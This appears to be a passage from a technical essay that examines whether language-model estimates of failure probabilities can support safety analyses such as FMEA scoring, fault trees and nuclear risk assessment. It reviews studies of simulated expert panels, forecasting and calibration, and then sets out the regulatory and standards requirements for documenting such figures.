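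*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a study of software faults in autonomous heavy vehicles, shows how to reduce some of these problems. The raters worked from blinded material, and the researchers fixed their analysis plan before the rating began. They measured agreement between the two experts, and between each expert and two models acting as judges. They reported the models' ratings separately, partly because one of the models had generated the explanations under review and might rate them too highly. The study covered only 12 cases, so its results are descriptive.

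A more recent test of FMEA scores had a much better result. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, gave general-purpose language models diagrams of several automotive systems and had them produce a full FMEA table. The models were 92% accurate in reading the signals and classifying the components, and 70 to 90% accurate on the three scores, when judged against a reference that draws on more than 12 years of functional safety experience.

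The study describes its reference as "expert-validated". That would be strong evidence if the expert had scored every failure before seeing the model's scores, but much weaker if the expert had only corrected model scores that seemed wrong. It also matters whether a 6 counts as correct when the expert says 7. Even on the most favourable reading, an error in any one of the three scores normally makes the product wrong. If the errors were independent, all three scores would be right for between 0.7³ = 34% and 0.9³ = 73% of the failures.

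### What a one-point difference does

An error of one point sounds harmless, but its effect depends on the other scores and on where it falls on the scale. Take a failure with a severity of 8, an occurrence of 3 and a detection score of 4:

| Change | S, O, D | Product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 3, 4 | 96 |
| Occurrence one point higher | 8, 4, 4 | 128 |
| All three one point higher | 9, 4, 5 | 180 |
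| All three one point lower | 7, 2, 3 | 42 |

Two assessors who are each within one point of the original on every score could therefore arrive at 42 and 180, a difference of more than a factor of four. If the company investigates every failure that scores above 100, only the second assessor's score would lead to an investigation. Raising an occurrence score from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 11%.

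The deeper problem is that the scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. A failure with an occurrence score of 8 is more frequent than one with a score of 4, but not necessarily twice as frequent. If a company defines a score of 3 as one failure in 100,000 uses and 4 as one in 10,000, moving from 3 to 4 makes the failure ten times as frequent but raises the product of the scores by only a third.

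Multiplying ordinal scores can produce a ranking that depends on how the scale was numbered. Suppose failure A scores 6 for severity and 2 for occurrence, failure B scores 3 for both, and their detection scores are equal. A ranks first, because its severity and occurrence multiply to 12 and B's multiply to 9. If the occurrence scale is renumbered so that 3 becomes 5 and 2 stays the same, B's product rises to 15 and B ranks first, even though the order of the categories and the judgement of each failure haven't changed.

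A risk priority number is therefore not a probability, even when divided by 1,000, and a solver can't use it. An occurrence score could provide a rough probability range for a basic event if the company's scale defines what each score means. In the example above, if a language model's score were wrong by one point, the basic event probability in the fault tree would be wrong by a factor of ten. An accuracy of 90% on FMEA scores may be quite useful for deciding what to look at first, but it doesn't show that a model can estimate failure probabilities.

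### The likelihood of an accident

*Modeling Dynamic Risk Perception Using Large Language Model (LLM) Agents*, a study of Chemical Safety Board reports, compared human judgement with the probabilities its GPT-4o agent gave after each warning sign. The researchers used ten reports to check the agent before running it on the other 90.

The study's first two authors, who have experience in process safety and risk assessment, gave their own probabilities at each stage, using the same background and sequence of signs as the agent. This is better than having them approve the agent's answers. The agent's probabilities differed from theirs by less than 0.08 on average, and matched or came close in 87% of cases.

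However, the researchers had also used those ten reports to design the agent, and had adjusted it repeatedly until its output fitted human expectations. The 0.08 therefore shows that they could make the agent agree with two particular people on those ten accidents. They didn't repeat the comparison on the other 90 reports, which would have shown whether the agreement held for new cases.

A difference of 0.08 is also small only in the middle of the scale. Most of the agent's first estimates lay between 0.02 and 0.10. If an assessor gives 0.02 and the agent gives 0.10, the estimates differ by 0.08, but the agent's is five times as high. For a basic event with a probability of 1E-3, an estimate of 0.08 would also be within 0.08 of the correct value, but 80 times as high.

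Some of the study's figures are hard to reconcile. The probability rises from 0.08 after the first sign to a median of 0.77 after the fourth, or about 23 percentage points per sign. But the study reports an average rise of 8 points per sign, and 12 for the accident with the steepest rise.

Even perfect agreement with the two authors would not show that the probabilities were right, because every report describes an accident that happened. Suppose that 1,000 sites show four similar warning signs in the same week and one of them has an accident. The correct probability is then 0.001, but only the site with the accident gets a report. Someone who reads that report will be impressed by the agent's 0.77, and would be even more impressed by an agent that always gave a probability of 1, but 0.77 is 770 times too high for the whole group.

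The agent's estimates could also have been high for other reasons. Its instructions told it to estimate the probability of a major accident given a series of "precursors", a word that suggests an accident will follow. The reports are public and go back to 2000, so GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the accidents. The assessors were also working with accident reports and had much the same reasons to give high estimates, so a shared bias would have made the agent's estimates match theirs.

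According to the study, the NRC has catalogued 954 precursors, or warning signs, in US power reactors, and hardly any of them ended in damage to a reactor core. A model that gave most of them a 0.77 probability of core damage would be plainly wrong.

*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play the control room operators at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The simulated Three Mile Island crew took 134.8 minutes to correct its wrong diagnosis, compared with about 138 minutes in reality. But the simulation lasted only about 150 minutes, and a separate moderator model secretly corrected the operators whenever they recovered in a historically implausible way. Because the moderator prevented early recovery, the simulation can't show how often a real crew would recover early, which is needed to estimate a human error probability. Even with the moderator's corrections,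 the simulated crews passed only 43.5% of the plausibility checks for Three Mile Island and 52.6% for Chernobyl.

### Expert judgement is already the accepted source

Someone who wants to use a model's estimates could object that these requirements are too strict, and that if a model gives the same answers as experts, its answers should be just as acceptable. Risk analysts have relied on expert judgement to estimate probabilities without data since at least the large US reactor study of 1975. The practice was controversial for a long time, but most specialists now accept it if analysts apply it with care. *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, a University of Maryland dissertation, notes that human reliability analysts lack validated models and data. Hildebrandt describes their field as dependent on experts and inconsistent from one analyst to the next.

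Nobody should expect a model to prove a probability that no human could prove. But analysts have procedures for finding out how good each expert is, and don't accept a number merely because an expert gave it. The railway study by Yang and colleagues shows how demanding these procedures can be.

Yang and colleagues held in-person interviews with 16 railway specialists who had an average of 29 years' experience. For each quantity, every specialist gave a value with a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a value with a 5% chance of being too low. The specialists also answered seed questions, whose answers only the researchers knew. The researchers used Cooke's classical model, which gives more weight to people who do well on the seed questions.

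If a specialist is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value. With p for these expected shares and s for the shares actually observed, the mismatch is

I = Σ sⱼ × ln(sⱼ / pⱼ)

The calibration score is the probability that a well calibrated person would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. It is calculated by comparing 2 × N × I with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, where N is the number of seed questions.

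Yang and colleagues used nine seed questions for error probabilities. If all nine true answers fall inside one specialist's ranges, four below the middle value and five above it, the mismatch is 0.11 and the calibration score is 0.57. Another specialist is overconfident and gives ranges that are too narrow. If two answers fall below those ranges, three fall above them, and the other four are split evenly around the middle value, the mismatch is 0.65 and the score is 0.0085. If the two specialists are otherwise equally informative, the overconfident one gets about one sixty-seventh of the other's weight, and the method may drop that person.

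Years of experience would not have revealed this difference. Collier and colleagues chose their respondents by experience, and the Chemical Safety Board study relied on its own authors. Neither study used seed questions. The assessors may have been excellent, but their accuracy is unknown, so a model's agreement with them does not establish that the model is accurate.

Structured elicitation also has weaknesses. Yang and colleagues took the answers to their seed questions from older methods of human reliability analysis and related research, so some of the "known" answers may be partly expert judgement. Their results are also very uncertain. For a maintenance worker making a diagnosis, the combined estimate has a median of 1E-4 and a mean of 2.79E-3, which is 28 times the median and above the 95th percentile of 1E-3. A few high answers must have pulled the mean up, and the top event probability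 could depend heavily on whether an analyst enters the mean or the median.

This uncertainty makes a model's agreement with experts less reassuring, because the model's error relative to the experts can compound the experts' own error. If experts are within a factor of 10 of the true probability and a model is within a factor of 3 of the experts, the model could be wrong by as much as a factor of 30. The two errors could also partly cancel, but comparing the model only with the experts doesn't show which has happened.

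## Model estimates tested against known answers

When the right answer is known, researchers can measure a model's error directly instead of comparing its estimate with another opinion. Nobody knows the true value of a top event probability like 4.5E-5, so the tests use quantities that are easier to observe, such as how often a piece of software succeeds at a task. Lorenz and Fritz ran the most thorough of these tests on their simulated Delphi panels.

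### How the simulated panel works

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, and a 1990 US risk assessment of five nuclear plants needed several hundred experts. Replacing the experts with a language model makes the method much cheaper. All the runs Lorenz and Fritz report cost about $530 in total.

Every simulated panellist gets the same description of the quantity and the same evidence. The personas fit the subject, so a panel on cybersecurity includes a threat analyst and a compliance officer. Each panellist gives an estimate and a plausible range, then revises both after reading the mediator's summary.

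The final answer is the mean of the last round's estimates, or the median if a few extreme values would distort the mean. Every panellist's estimate has equal weight, whereas the railway study by Yang and colleagues gave more weight to specialists who had done well on questions with known answers.

### Hiding one result at a time

Three public benchmarks, BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym, record how often AI systems complete cybersecurity tasks. Lorenz and Fritz hid one success rate at a time and had a panel estimate it from the remaining rates and from descriptions of the systems. On BountyBench, which has separate rates for three types of task, they hid one system's rate for one type.

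| | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems with known results | 10 | 20 | 23 |
| Correlation with the true rates, GPT-5.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with the true rates, Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Mean error in percentage points, GPT-5.1 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Mean error in percentage points, Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Mean error when guessing the average of the other results | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

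The panels' errors were between a quarter and a half of what simple averaging would give. Two models with downloadable weights, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well.

The correlations for BountyBench somewhat overstate the panels' skill, though, because its task types differ so much in difficulty. No system succeeded more than 12.5% of the time on one type, while the best systems reached 90% on another. Predicting the average for each type would already give a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

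The test also left out most of the Delphi method. Each estimate was the average of five personas' answers from a single round, with no mediator and no revision. The errors in the table therefore measure how well the models estimate from good evidence, but not whether discussion improves the estimates.

Lorenz and Fritz also checked calibration by sorting the estimates into ten 10-point bands and comparing the average estimate in each band with the average true rate. The weighted difference was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. Chance alone could explain a difference of that size on BountyBench and Cybench, where each rate comes from only 40 tasks. On CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks, chance would explain at most about 0.6 points, so the models' differences of 2.2 to 2.6 points must be mostly real. The largest deviation came where the hidden system was better than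 every system the panel had seen. An engineer would face the same difficulty with a new valve that is supposed to be more reliable than any on record.

### What five points means for a rare failure

An error of five percentage points (0.05) is small for most of the success rates, but it is about 1,100 times Jahanian's top event probability of 4.5E-5.

Even for a single component, the error would be large. Each of Jahanian's valves has a failure probability of 6.553E-3. If a panel estimated this five percentage points too high, at 0.0566, the pair would contribute 0.0566², or 3.2E-3, which is 75 times the correct figure. The safety function would appear to be in level 2 instead of level 4.

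A panel might well make smaller errors on smaller quantities, but the benchmarks can't show this. Four of the ten systems on BountyBench failed all 40 tasks of the hardest type. By the same calculation as for failure-free demands, a system with a true success rate of 7% would still have a 5% chance of failing all 40. The true rate could be 7% or 0.007%, so we can't tell which of those estimates would be more accurate.

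The calibration measure has the same weakness. Suppose a panel gave a probability of 1% to a thousand events whose true probability was 1E-5. All the estimates would fall in the lowest band, and the difference between estimate and truth would be about one percentage point. The panel would have a better calibration result than either model had on any of the benchmarks, even though its estimates were a thousand times too high.

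### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests provide many more known answers, because each event eventually happens or doesn't. AI systems have become very good at these contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The comparison relies on extrapolation, because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Professional forecasters still finished ahead of the bots in a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026, but in September an AI won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

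The best of these systems search for current information and combine several models, and results are much worse without such help. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave models only the text of questions from the betting site Polymarket. On questions settled after mid-2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Always predicting the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored 0.216. Newer versions did no better, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1. Both Opus versions are well behind the current models.

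The 0.216 also shows that both outcomes were common among these events. If the answer is "yes" for a share p of the questions, always forecasting p gives a Brier score of p(1 − p), which equals 0.216 when p is about 0.32 or 0.68.

No 2026 study among recent preprints appears to score language models' forecasts separately at very low probabilities. The contest results can't fill this gap because errors in that range barely affect ordinary scores. An AI that forecasts elections better than any human could still misjudge the probability that a relief valve fails by a factor of a hundred.

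One weakness that researchers have found on ordinary questions, in estimating conditional probabilities, would matter for a fault tree. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on questions about what would happen if something else happened first. The experts its author spoke to expected gradual improvement, and a new test is under way. Dependence between components is a conditional probability. If 5% of failures are shared, for example, the chance that Jahanian's second valve fails, given that the first has failed, is about 0.056 instead of 0.0066.

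Language models also tend to be too optimistic in their probability estimates. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether models systematically give positive outcomes higher probabilities than negative ones. All 16 models were biased, and 14 were optimistic. Only Anthropic's frontier models were pessimistic. The usual calibration measures don't reveal this bias because they ignore the direction of errors. Direction is crucial in a safety analysis because an optimistic model would tend to underestimate the probability of failure.

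Asking a model for words instead of numbers can also mislead. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models attach higher probabilities than people do to expressions such as "unlikely". An engineer who reads a model's statement that a fault is unlikely may therefore assume a lower probability than the model would give as a number.

### When the evidence is missing

Lorenz and Fritz repeated their benchmark tests with the names of the benchmark and the AI systems hidden, leaving only a list of numbers. The correlation between the estimates and the true rates fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym.

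Guessing near the average of the visible results can produce these negative values. When the hidden result is high, the average of the remaining results is slightly lower than usual, so the guess is lower too. The models did little more than this. Most of the improvement came from telling them which AI systems the results belonged to. Describing the benchmark alone made hardly any difference.

This is desirable, since an estimator's answers should depend on relevant evidence. It also means that the good results apply only when somebody supplies such evidence. Estimating one system's success rate from those of 19 similar systems is like estimating a pump's failure rate from the records of 19 similar pumps. An engineer who asks a chatbot how often a pump fails, without supplying any records, is giving it a quite different task.

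In a further check closer to that situation, Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to estimate each system's success rate on Cybench without giving them any other results or descriptions. The mean error rose from 4.5 to 18.9 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 13.4 for Opus 4.1. GPT-5.1's error was only slightly lower than the 20.0 points from guessing the average of the other results.

The check tested whether the models had memorised the benchmark, and the large errors suggest that they hadn't. It is a rather harsh test of memory in general, because 11 of the 20 results appeared after GPT-5.1's training data ended and eight appeared after Opus 4.1's. A model might find it much easier to reproduce failure rates from an old and widely copied engineering handbook.

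### Component failure rates

It is still unclear whether models can reproduce such failure rates. No recent preprint appears to compare failure rates given by a language model with those in a published reliability database, although an engineering journal may have published such a comparison.

Such a test would be harder to interpret than it sounds, because the databases disagree. *A reliability data aggregation method for fusion-oriented research facilities* (2026) brings together published failure rates for equipment such as high-voltage transformers and radio-frequency amplifiers:

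| Component | Lowest mean rate per hour | Highest mean rate per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-voltage transformer | 7.3E-6 | 7.9E-4 | 108 |
| Radio-frequency amplifier | 4.5E-6 | 4.92E-2 | about 11,000 |

The sources differ by far more than the uncertainty each one reports. For the transformer, the range is 4.5E-6 to 1.1E-5 in the source with the lowest rate and 4.9E-4 to 1.2E-3 in the source with the highest. The sources may cover different designs or operating conditions, or count different things as failures.

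A model could therefore reproduce one published transformer rate exactly and still be wrong by a factor of 100 for the transformer in question. For a redundant pair of identical components, the estimated probability that both fail would then be wrong by a factor of roughly 10,000. A human analyst using the same handbook can make the same mistake, but would normally record which entry the rate came from.

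### Ranges that miss the answer

An analyst can partly make up for an uncertain estimate by using a range and calculating how much the top event probability changes across it. This works only if the range is wide enough to contain the true value.

In the benchmark tests, the panellists' plausible ranges contained the true success rate in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as confidence intervals, and the panellists didn't attach a particular level of confidence to them. But models also did poorly in an experiment that specified a confidence level. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked several models rough estimation questions with known answers, and told them to give ranges they were 99% sure of. The ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time.

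Epstein and colleagues explain this with a theory that models behave as if the extremes of their own uncertainty didn't exist. They also corrected the ranges by measuring how far they miss on questions with known answers and widening the others accordingly. The adjusted ranges reached 99%. Doing this for component failures would require many known failure rates for comparable equipment, which are missing when someone asks a model to fill a gap.

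Disagreement within a simulated panel is no better a guide to the uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz used simulated experts to repeat a study originally done with human experts. Estimates from different personas on the same model were 2.4 percentage points apart in the first round, but only 0.5 points apart after the mediator's summary. Debate between copies reduced disagreement in a similar way in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment. Estimates from the same persona on two different models were 4.8 points apart at first and still 4.4 points apart after the summary. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend looking at the first-round spread and at the differences between models instead.

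### Three studies with human experts

Lorenz and Fritz also gave their panels the questions from three earlier studies with human experts. The right answers to these questions are unknown, so comparing the panels' answers with the experts' has the same limits as measuring agreement with assessors in industrial studies. The comparison is still informative because the experts had answered independently.

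In the first study, two separate human panels estimated how likely attackers with AI help were to succeed at a difficult task, depending on what the AI could do. The panels' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5.0 points of the higher panel's and therefore at least 11.6 points from the lower panel's. Opus 4.1's estimates were higher than either panel's.

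*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the second study. It comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, and Fritz is also an author. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated ten quantities. The simulated panels stayed close to the experts' medians on probabilities, but not always on quantities without an upper limit. The experts' median for the number of criminal groups that would use the most capable AI was 30. GPT-5.1's panel gave 27 and Opus 4.1's gave 175.

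The third study, from 2019, was about how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 with strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. The published results may have been in both models' training data, so even the agreement that occurred is weak evidence.

In general, the models' estimates were closest to people's when the questions supplied a starting value and asked about small changes from it. They differed more when a question required going far beyond the data, as a question about a rare failure with no records would.

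### An ambiguous question about ransoms

One large disagreement had a simple cause. In the second study, the panels had to estimate the average ransom that attackers would collect. The information sheet stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. It was unclear whether the average should include the victims who pay nothing. If it does, the starting value is

0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000

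The human experts left these victims out. Four of the five panellists on each model included them. Lorenz and Fritz found this by reading the models' reasoning, then reworded the question and ran it again. These are the first-round medians:

| Panel | Least capable AI | Most capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, original question | $180,000 | $220,000 |
| Opus 4.1, original question | $175,000 | $575,000 |
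| GPT-5.1, reworded question | $575,000 | $700,000 |
| Opus 4.1, reworded question | $575,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Human experts | $550,000 | $750,000 |

This was a reasonable misunderstanding. Being able to change one sentence and repeat the study is an advantage, because reconvening nine experts would be much harder.

But the feedback round had made the problem worse. One Opus panellist had interpreted the question as the human experts did and started at $575,000. After reading that this was much higher than the others' estimates, it lowered its estimate to $275,000. The equivalent GPT-5.1 panellist kept its estimate and correctly explained the difference. The Delphi method relies on people defending unusual answers when they have good reasons, which happened in one of the two panels here.

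Opus 4.1's written reasons would not have helped much in spotting its misunderstanding either. They mentioned only things like modest increases, and the $165,000 appeared only in the longer reasoning the model produced before its answer. Lorenz and Fritz knew to look there because the human figures were about three times as high as the model's. If a model supplied a basic event probability that no person had estimated, an analyst would have no sign of a misunderstanding.

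The same mistake can occur in many places in a fault tree. "The probability that the valve fails" could mean per hour, per demand or per year, and "the probability that the second valve fails" may or may not be conditional on the first having already failed.

### Filling a whole risk model

SaferAI has used simulated experts on a much larger scale. Its researchers built nine models of how criminals or states might use AI in cyberattacks. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage. The nine human experts covered only one of the models, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert per round. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five personas, provided estimates for the other eight. The researchers used a single round because a second one hadn't noticeably improved the estimates.

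*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes four tests that the researchers ran before relying on the method. It summarises the results in words, and the figures are in a technical report.

| Test | Outcome | What was known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how long human teams needed for benchmark tasks | Estimates reflected differences in difficulty | The actual times |
| Make the attackers' AI more capable | Estimated risk rose | Only the direction |
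| Change the skill of attackers or the strength of defences | Estimates changed sensibly | Only the direction |
| Compare trends and reasons with two human groups | Close match with one group | Only other opinions |

Only the first test has known answers, and those answers are times rather than probabilities. A model could pass the second and third tests even if all its estimates were ten times too low, because the estimates would still rise and fall in the right places.

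The larger study only partly reproduced the second result. Murray and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI, even though its instructions specified that this AI could do everything the weaker one could. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with the AI's capability. The researchers suggest that the model's estimates may have depended on how relevant each example task was, or that their own ranking of the tasks may have been wrong.

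People weren't perfectly consistent either. One expert gave a value that was a third of the starting value for a world without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the starting value.

The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. The risk model multiplies these probabilities because an attack succeeds only if every step does. If six steps are each 6% too low in relative terms, the product is 31% too low, which is tolerable. But the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the human ones. If two such estimates are each 70% lower, their product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 times the human figure, or about 11 times lower. Murray and colleagues found that the human estimates of the total increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times as high as the model's.

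Raising a model's estimates to correct for this would not work for every model. Sonnet 4.5 tended to give lower quantities than the nine experts, but Opus 4.1, from the same company, gave far higher numbers of attackers when Lorenz and Fritz ran panels of it on the same questions with different prompts. Raising those numbers would have moved them further from the experts' estimates, which may themselves be wrong.

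SaferAI also tested one of its human reviewers, which is less common. Before sending an expert twelve probabilities to check, it replaced three of them, and the reasons given for them, with false ones. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who misses 63% of such errors would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The size of the errors also matters, since a probability of 0.9 in place of 0.1 is much easier to notice than 1E-4 in place of 1E-3.

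Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, and they still list collecting estimates and validating risk models among the open questions. They point out that failures in nuclear and aerospace systems are easier to specify in advance than AI failures. Estimates about pumps and valves should therefore be easier to test than estimates about cybercrime, though most published tests are about cybercrime.

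### Several raised readings at once

All the tests so far concern single quantities. Safety often depends on a combination of conditions that would each be tolerable alone. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) tested whether models notice such combinations.

Workplace safety rules have a formula for exposure to several substances at once. With C for each measured concentration and L for its limit, the combined exposure is

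E = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

A value above 1 is a cause for concern even if every reading is below its own limit. In one of Iqbal's examples, the air contains carbon monoxide at 56 parts per million (limit 70), carbon dioxide at 1,640 parts per million (limit 2,000), fine dust at 44 micrograms per cubic metre (limit 55) and organic vapours at 810 parts per billion (limit 1,000). Together they give

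0.80 + 0.82 + 0.80 + 0.81 = 3.23

Iqbal gave five models 60 invented situations. When one reading exceeded its limit, the models recognised this in 97.5 to 100% of cases, even if it was only 1% too high. When several readings were raised but none exceeded its limit, they typically listed each one as safe, concluded that the room was safe, and rarely gave a warning. DeepSeek's score for recommending the right action fell from 0.764 out of 1 when a single limit was exceeded to 0.592 when several readings were raised. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 0.769 to 0.167, and GPT-4o's from 0.283 to zero.

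The size of the gap is uncertain because the automatic scoring seems to have been too strict. When several readings were raised, it was correct to say that each was still below its limit, yet no model scored above 0.292 for that comparison. The formula is also intended for substances with similar effects on the body, and it is debatable whether carbon dioxide and fine dust should be added together. All five models are now old or small, and a current one might do much better.

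Still, any system that checks readings one by one against a list of limits could plausibly make this mistake. A few lines of conventional code could calculate the sum every time, but an engineer would first have to decide which substances to include.

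## Checks needed before a figure informs a safety decision

An engineer who wants to use a language model's failure probability of, say, 4.5E-5 has to check the work behind it, because the model's good results on cybersecurity tasks or forecasting questions can't establish that the figure is right. Regulators and standards already call for such checks when people produce the figure, and most of them apply just as well to a language model's work.

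### What the US nuclear regulator expects

The main US guidance for today's commercial reactors is the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020). The NRC accepts other methods if they provide a sufficient basis for its findings, but the underlying regulations are binding. For example, a company with a combined licence to build and run a reactor must maintain a probabilistic risk assessment and upgrade it every four years.

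The guide combines the NRC staff's own position with standards from engineering societies and a peer review, in which qualified people record the assessment's strengths and weaknesses. Its technical expectations include these:

- The model represents the plant as people actually built it and run it.
- It includes common cause failures, human errors, and equipment that is out of service for testing or maintenance.
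- Failure probabilities draw on the plant's own records as well as general data, and come with an estimate of their uncertainty.
- The cut-off for discarding improbable cut sets is so low that lowering it further would not change the result.

Jahanian's safety function shows why maintenance is on the list. Suppose each valve is out of service for eight hours a year while the plant keeps running. During those hours the other valve has to act alone, which adds

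2 × (8 / 8,760) × 6.553E-3 = 1.2E-5

to the top event probability and raises it by 27%. A language model that has seen only the piping diagram can't know about those hours.

If a company follows the guide, NRC staff don't need to review the whole assessment in depth and can concentrate on the key assumptions and the peer reviewers' concerns. This saves effort, but if the peer reviewers miss a wrong gate in a fault tree, NRC staff may not check it either. The 2020 revision also endorses peer review requirements for newly developed methods, and using a language model to write fault trees could plausibly count as one. In August 2026 the NRC issued a revised guide for other reactor types, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), for trial use.

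### Rules for tools and data

IEC 61508, the standard that defines the safety integrity levels, has rules for the software tools that engineers use. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a presentation on tool qualification, describes three classes:

| Class | What the tool does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Contributes nothing to the safety system's code, even indirectly | Text editor |
| T2 | Tests or verifies the code, so it can miss an error but not create one | Static analysis tool |
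| T3 | Produces output that contributes to the code | Compiler |

A program that writes fault trees produces no code for the safety system, so it would probably fall into class T1. Tools in that class do not have to be qualified, that is, shown to be fit for their purpose. EL-Sayed criticises this gap because an error in a safety analysis tool can affect safety. For example, a wrong AND gate can lead a company to install one valve too few.

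According to the presentation, the planned third edition takes more account of risk. The evidence required for a tool depends on whether it can introduce errors or only miss them, on its impact on safety, and on how people detect its errors. For a tool that can introduce errors into a function with the highest safety impact, the required level of evidence is 4 if nobody has a way to detect them. The level falls to 3 if people would notice the errors in data derived from the tool's output, and to 1 if they would notice them in the output itself.

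The same principle makes sense for fault trees, because the more thoroughly people can check a tree, the less they have to trust whatever wrote it. Level 4 would also be very hard for a language model to reach, because the draft highly recommends a verified software architecture and tests of each module, and a language model's behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from a written design.

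The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, also combines the impact of a tool error with the chance that someone detects or prevents it. A company can then qualify the tool through a record of successful use, validation tests, an evaluation of how its makers developed it, or development under a safety standard. A record of use is the obvious route for a commercial chatbot, but it goes out of date quickly because AI companies replace their models every few months and IEC 61508 requires companies to qualify each new version of a T2 or T3 tool.

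The data requirements are stricter. According to *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industry, requires failure data to be credible, traceable, documented and justified, and to come from similar devices in a similar environment. An unsourced failure rate from a language model doesn't meet these requirements. These standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory.

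### Regulators on generative AI

After reviewing its regulations and more than 500 guides, the NRC concluded in 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. That conclusion was still on its website in November 2026. On this view, a probability from a language model has to meet the same requirements as any other.

Most other statements from nuclear regulators are advice or reports on trials. The Canadian, British and US regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). In May 2026 the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation reported on a seven-month "sandbox" in which regulators and companies explored how to provide assurance for new technology (ONR, 2026). The sandbox covered computer vision and data classification, so it has little bearing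 on fault trees. In Innovation News Network's *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation*, ONR also mentions work on language models and encourages trials before anyone adopts AI as established practice.

A strategy from the UK's Nuclear Institute proposes guidance on using generative AI for modelling and for safety cases, which are structured arguments that an installation is safe enough. This guidance would come closest to covering probabilities generated by language models, but it is only a proposal. In January 2026, the NRC was testing ChatGPT and Gemini for drafting and summarising non-sensitive material.

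### One figure from start to finish

Suppose a language model wrote the fault tree for Jahanian's function and supplied the valves' failure rate, and a solver returned 4.497E-5. The company wants to know whether it can claim level 4 (below 1E-4) or only level 3 (below 1E-3).

First, the engineer records where the figure came from. Hildebrandt recommends keeping the versions of the model and its instructions, the source documents and the changes that reviewers accepted. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard analysis tool that automatically logs every call to the model. By default, it stores only hashes of the prompts and answers, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the text. A hash can prove that a saved prompt is the original, but the prompt can't be recovered from it, so the engineer also needs to save the full text. Rerunning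 the model may not reproduce a lost answer, because AI providers don't guarantee the same output even with the same settings.

Next, each input needs a dated record. For the valves, the engineer might use the handbook by Ottermo and colleagues, which covers 54 oil and gas facilities, mostly off Norway. To produce it, equipment experts and plant staff classified about 30,000 maintenance records by hand. The engineer still has to check what the chosen rate covers, because the handbook has a separate entry for the small pilot valves that operate larger ones. A tree with one event per valve may therefore need both rates.

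Even a well-documented failure rate can be too low. One of the handbook's sources mainly includes failures found in functional tests. The handbook warns that this may make its rates optimistic for equipment such as valves, whose failures are also found between tests.

If nobody can find a record that supports the model's valve failure rate of 1.5E-6 per hour, the engineer should replace it with a documented rate. For example, the company's own records might show three failures in two million valve-hours, which happens to give the same rate.

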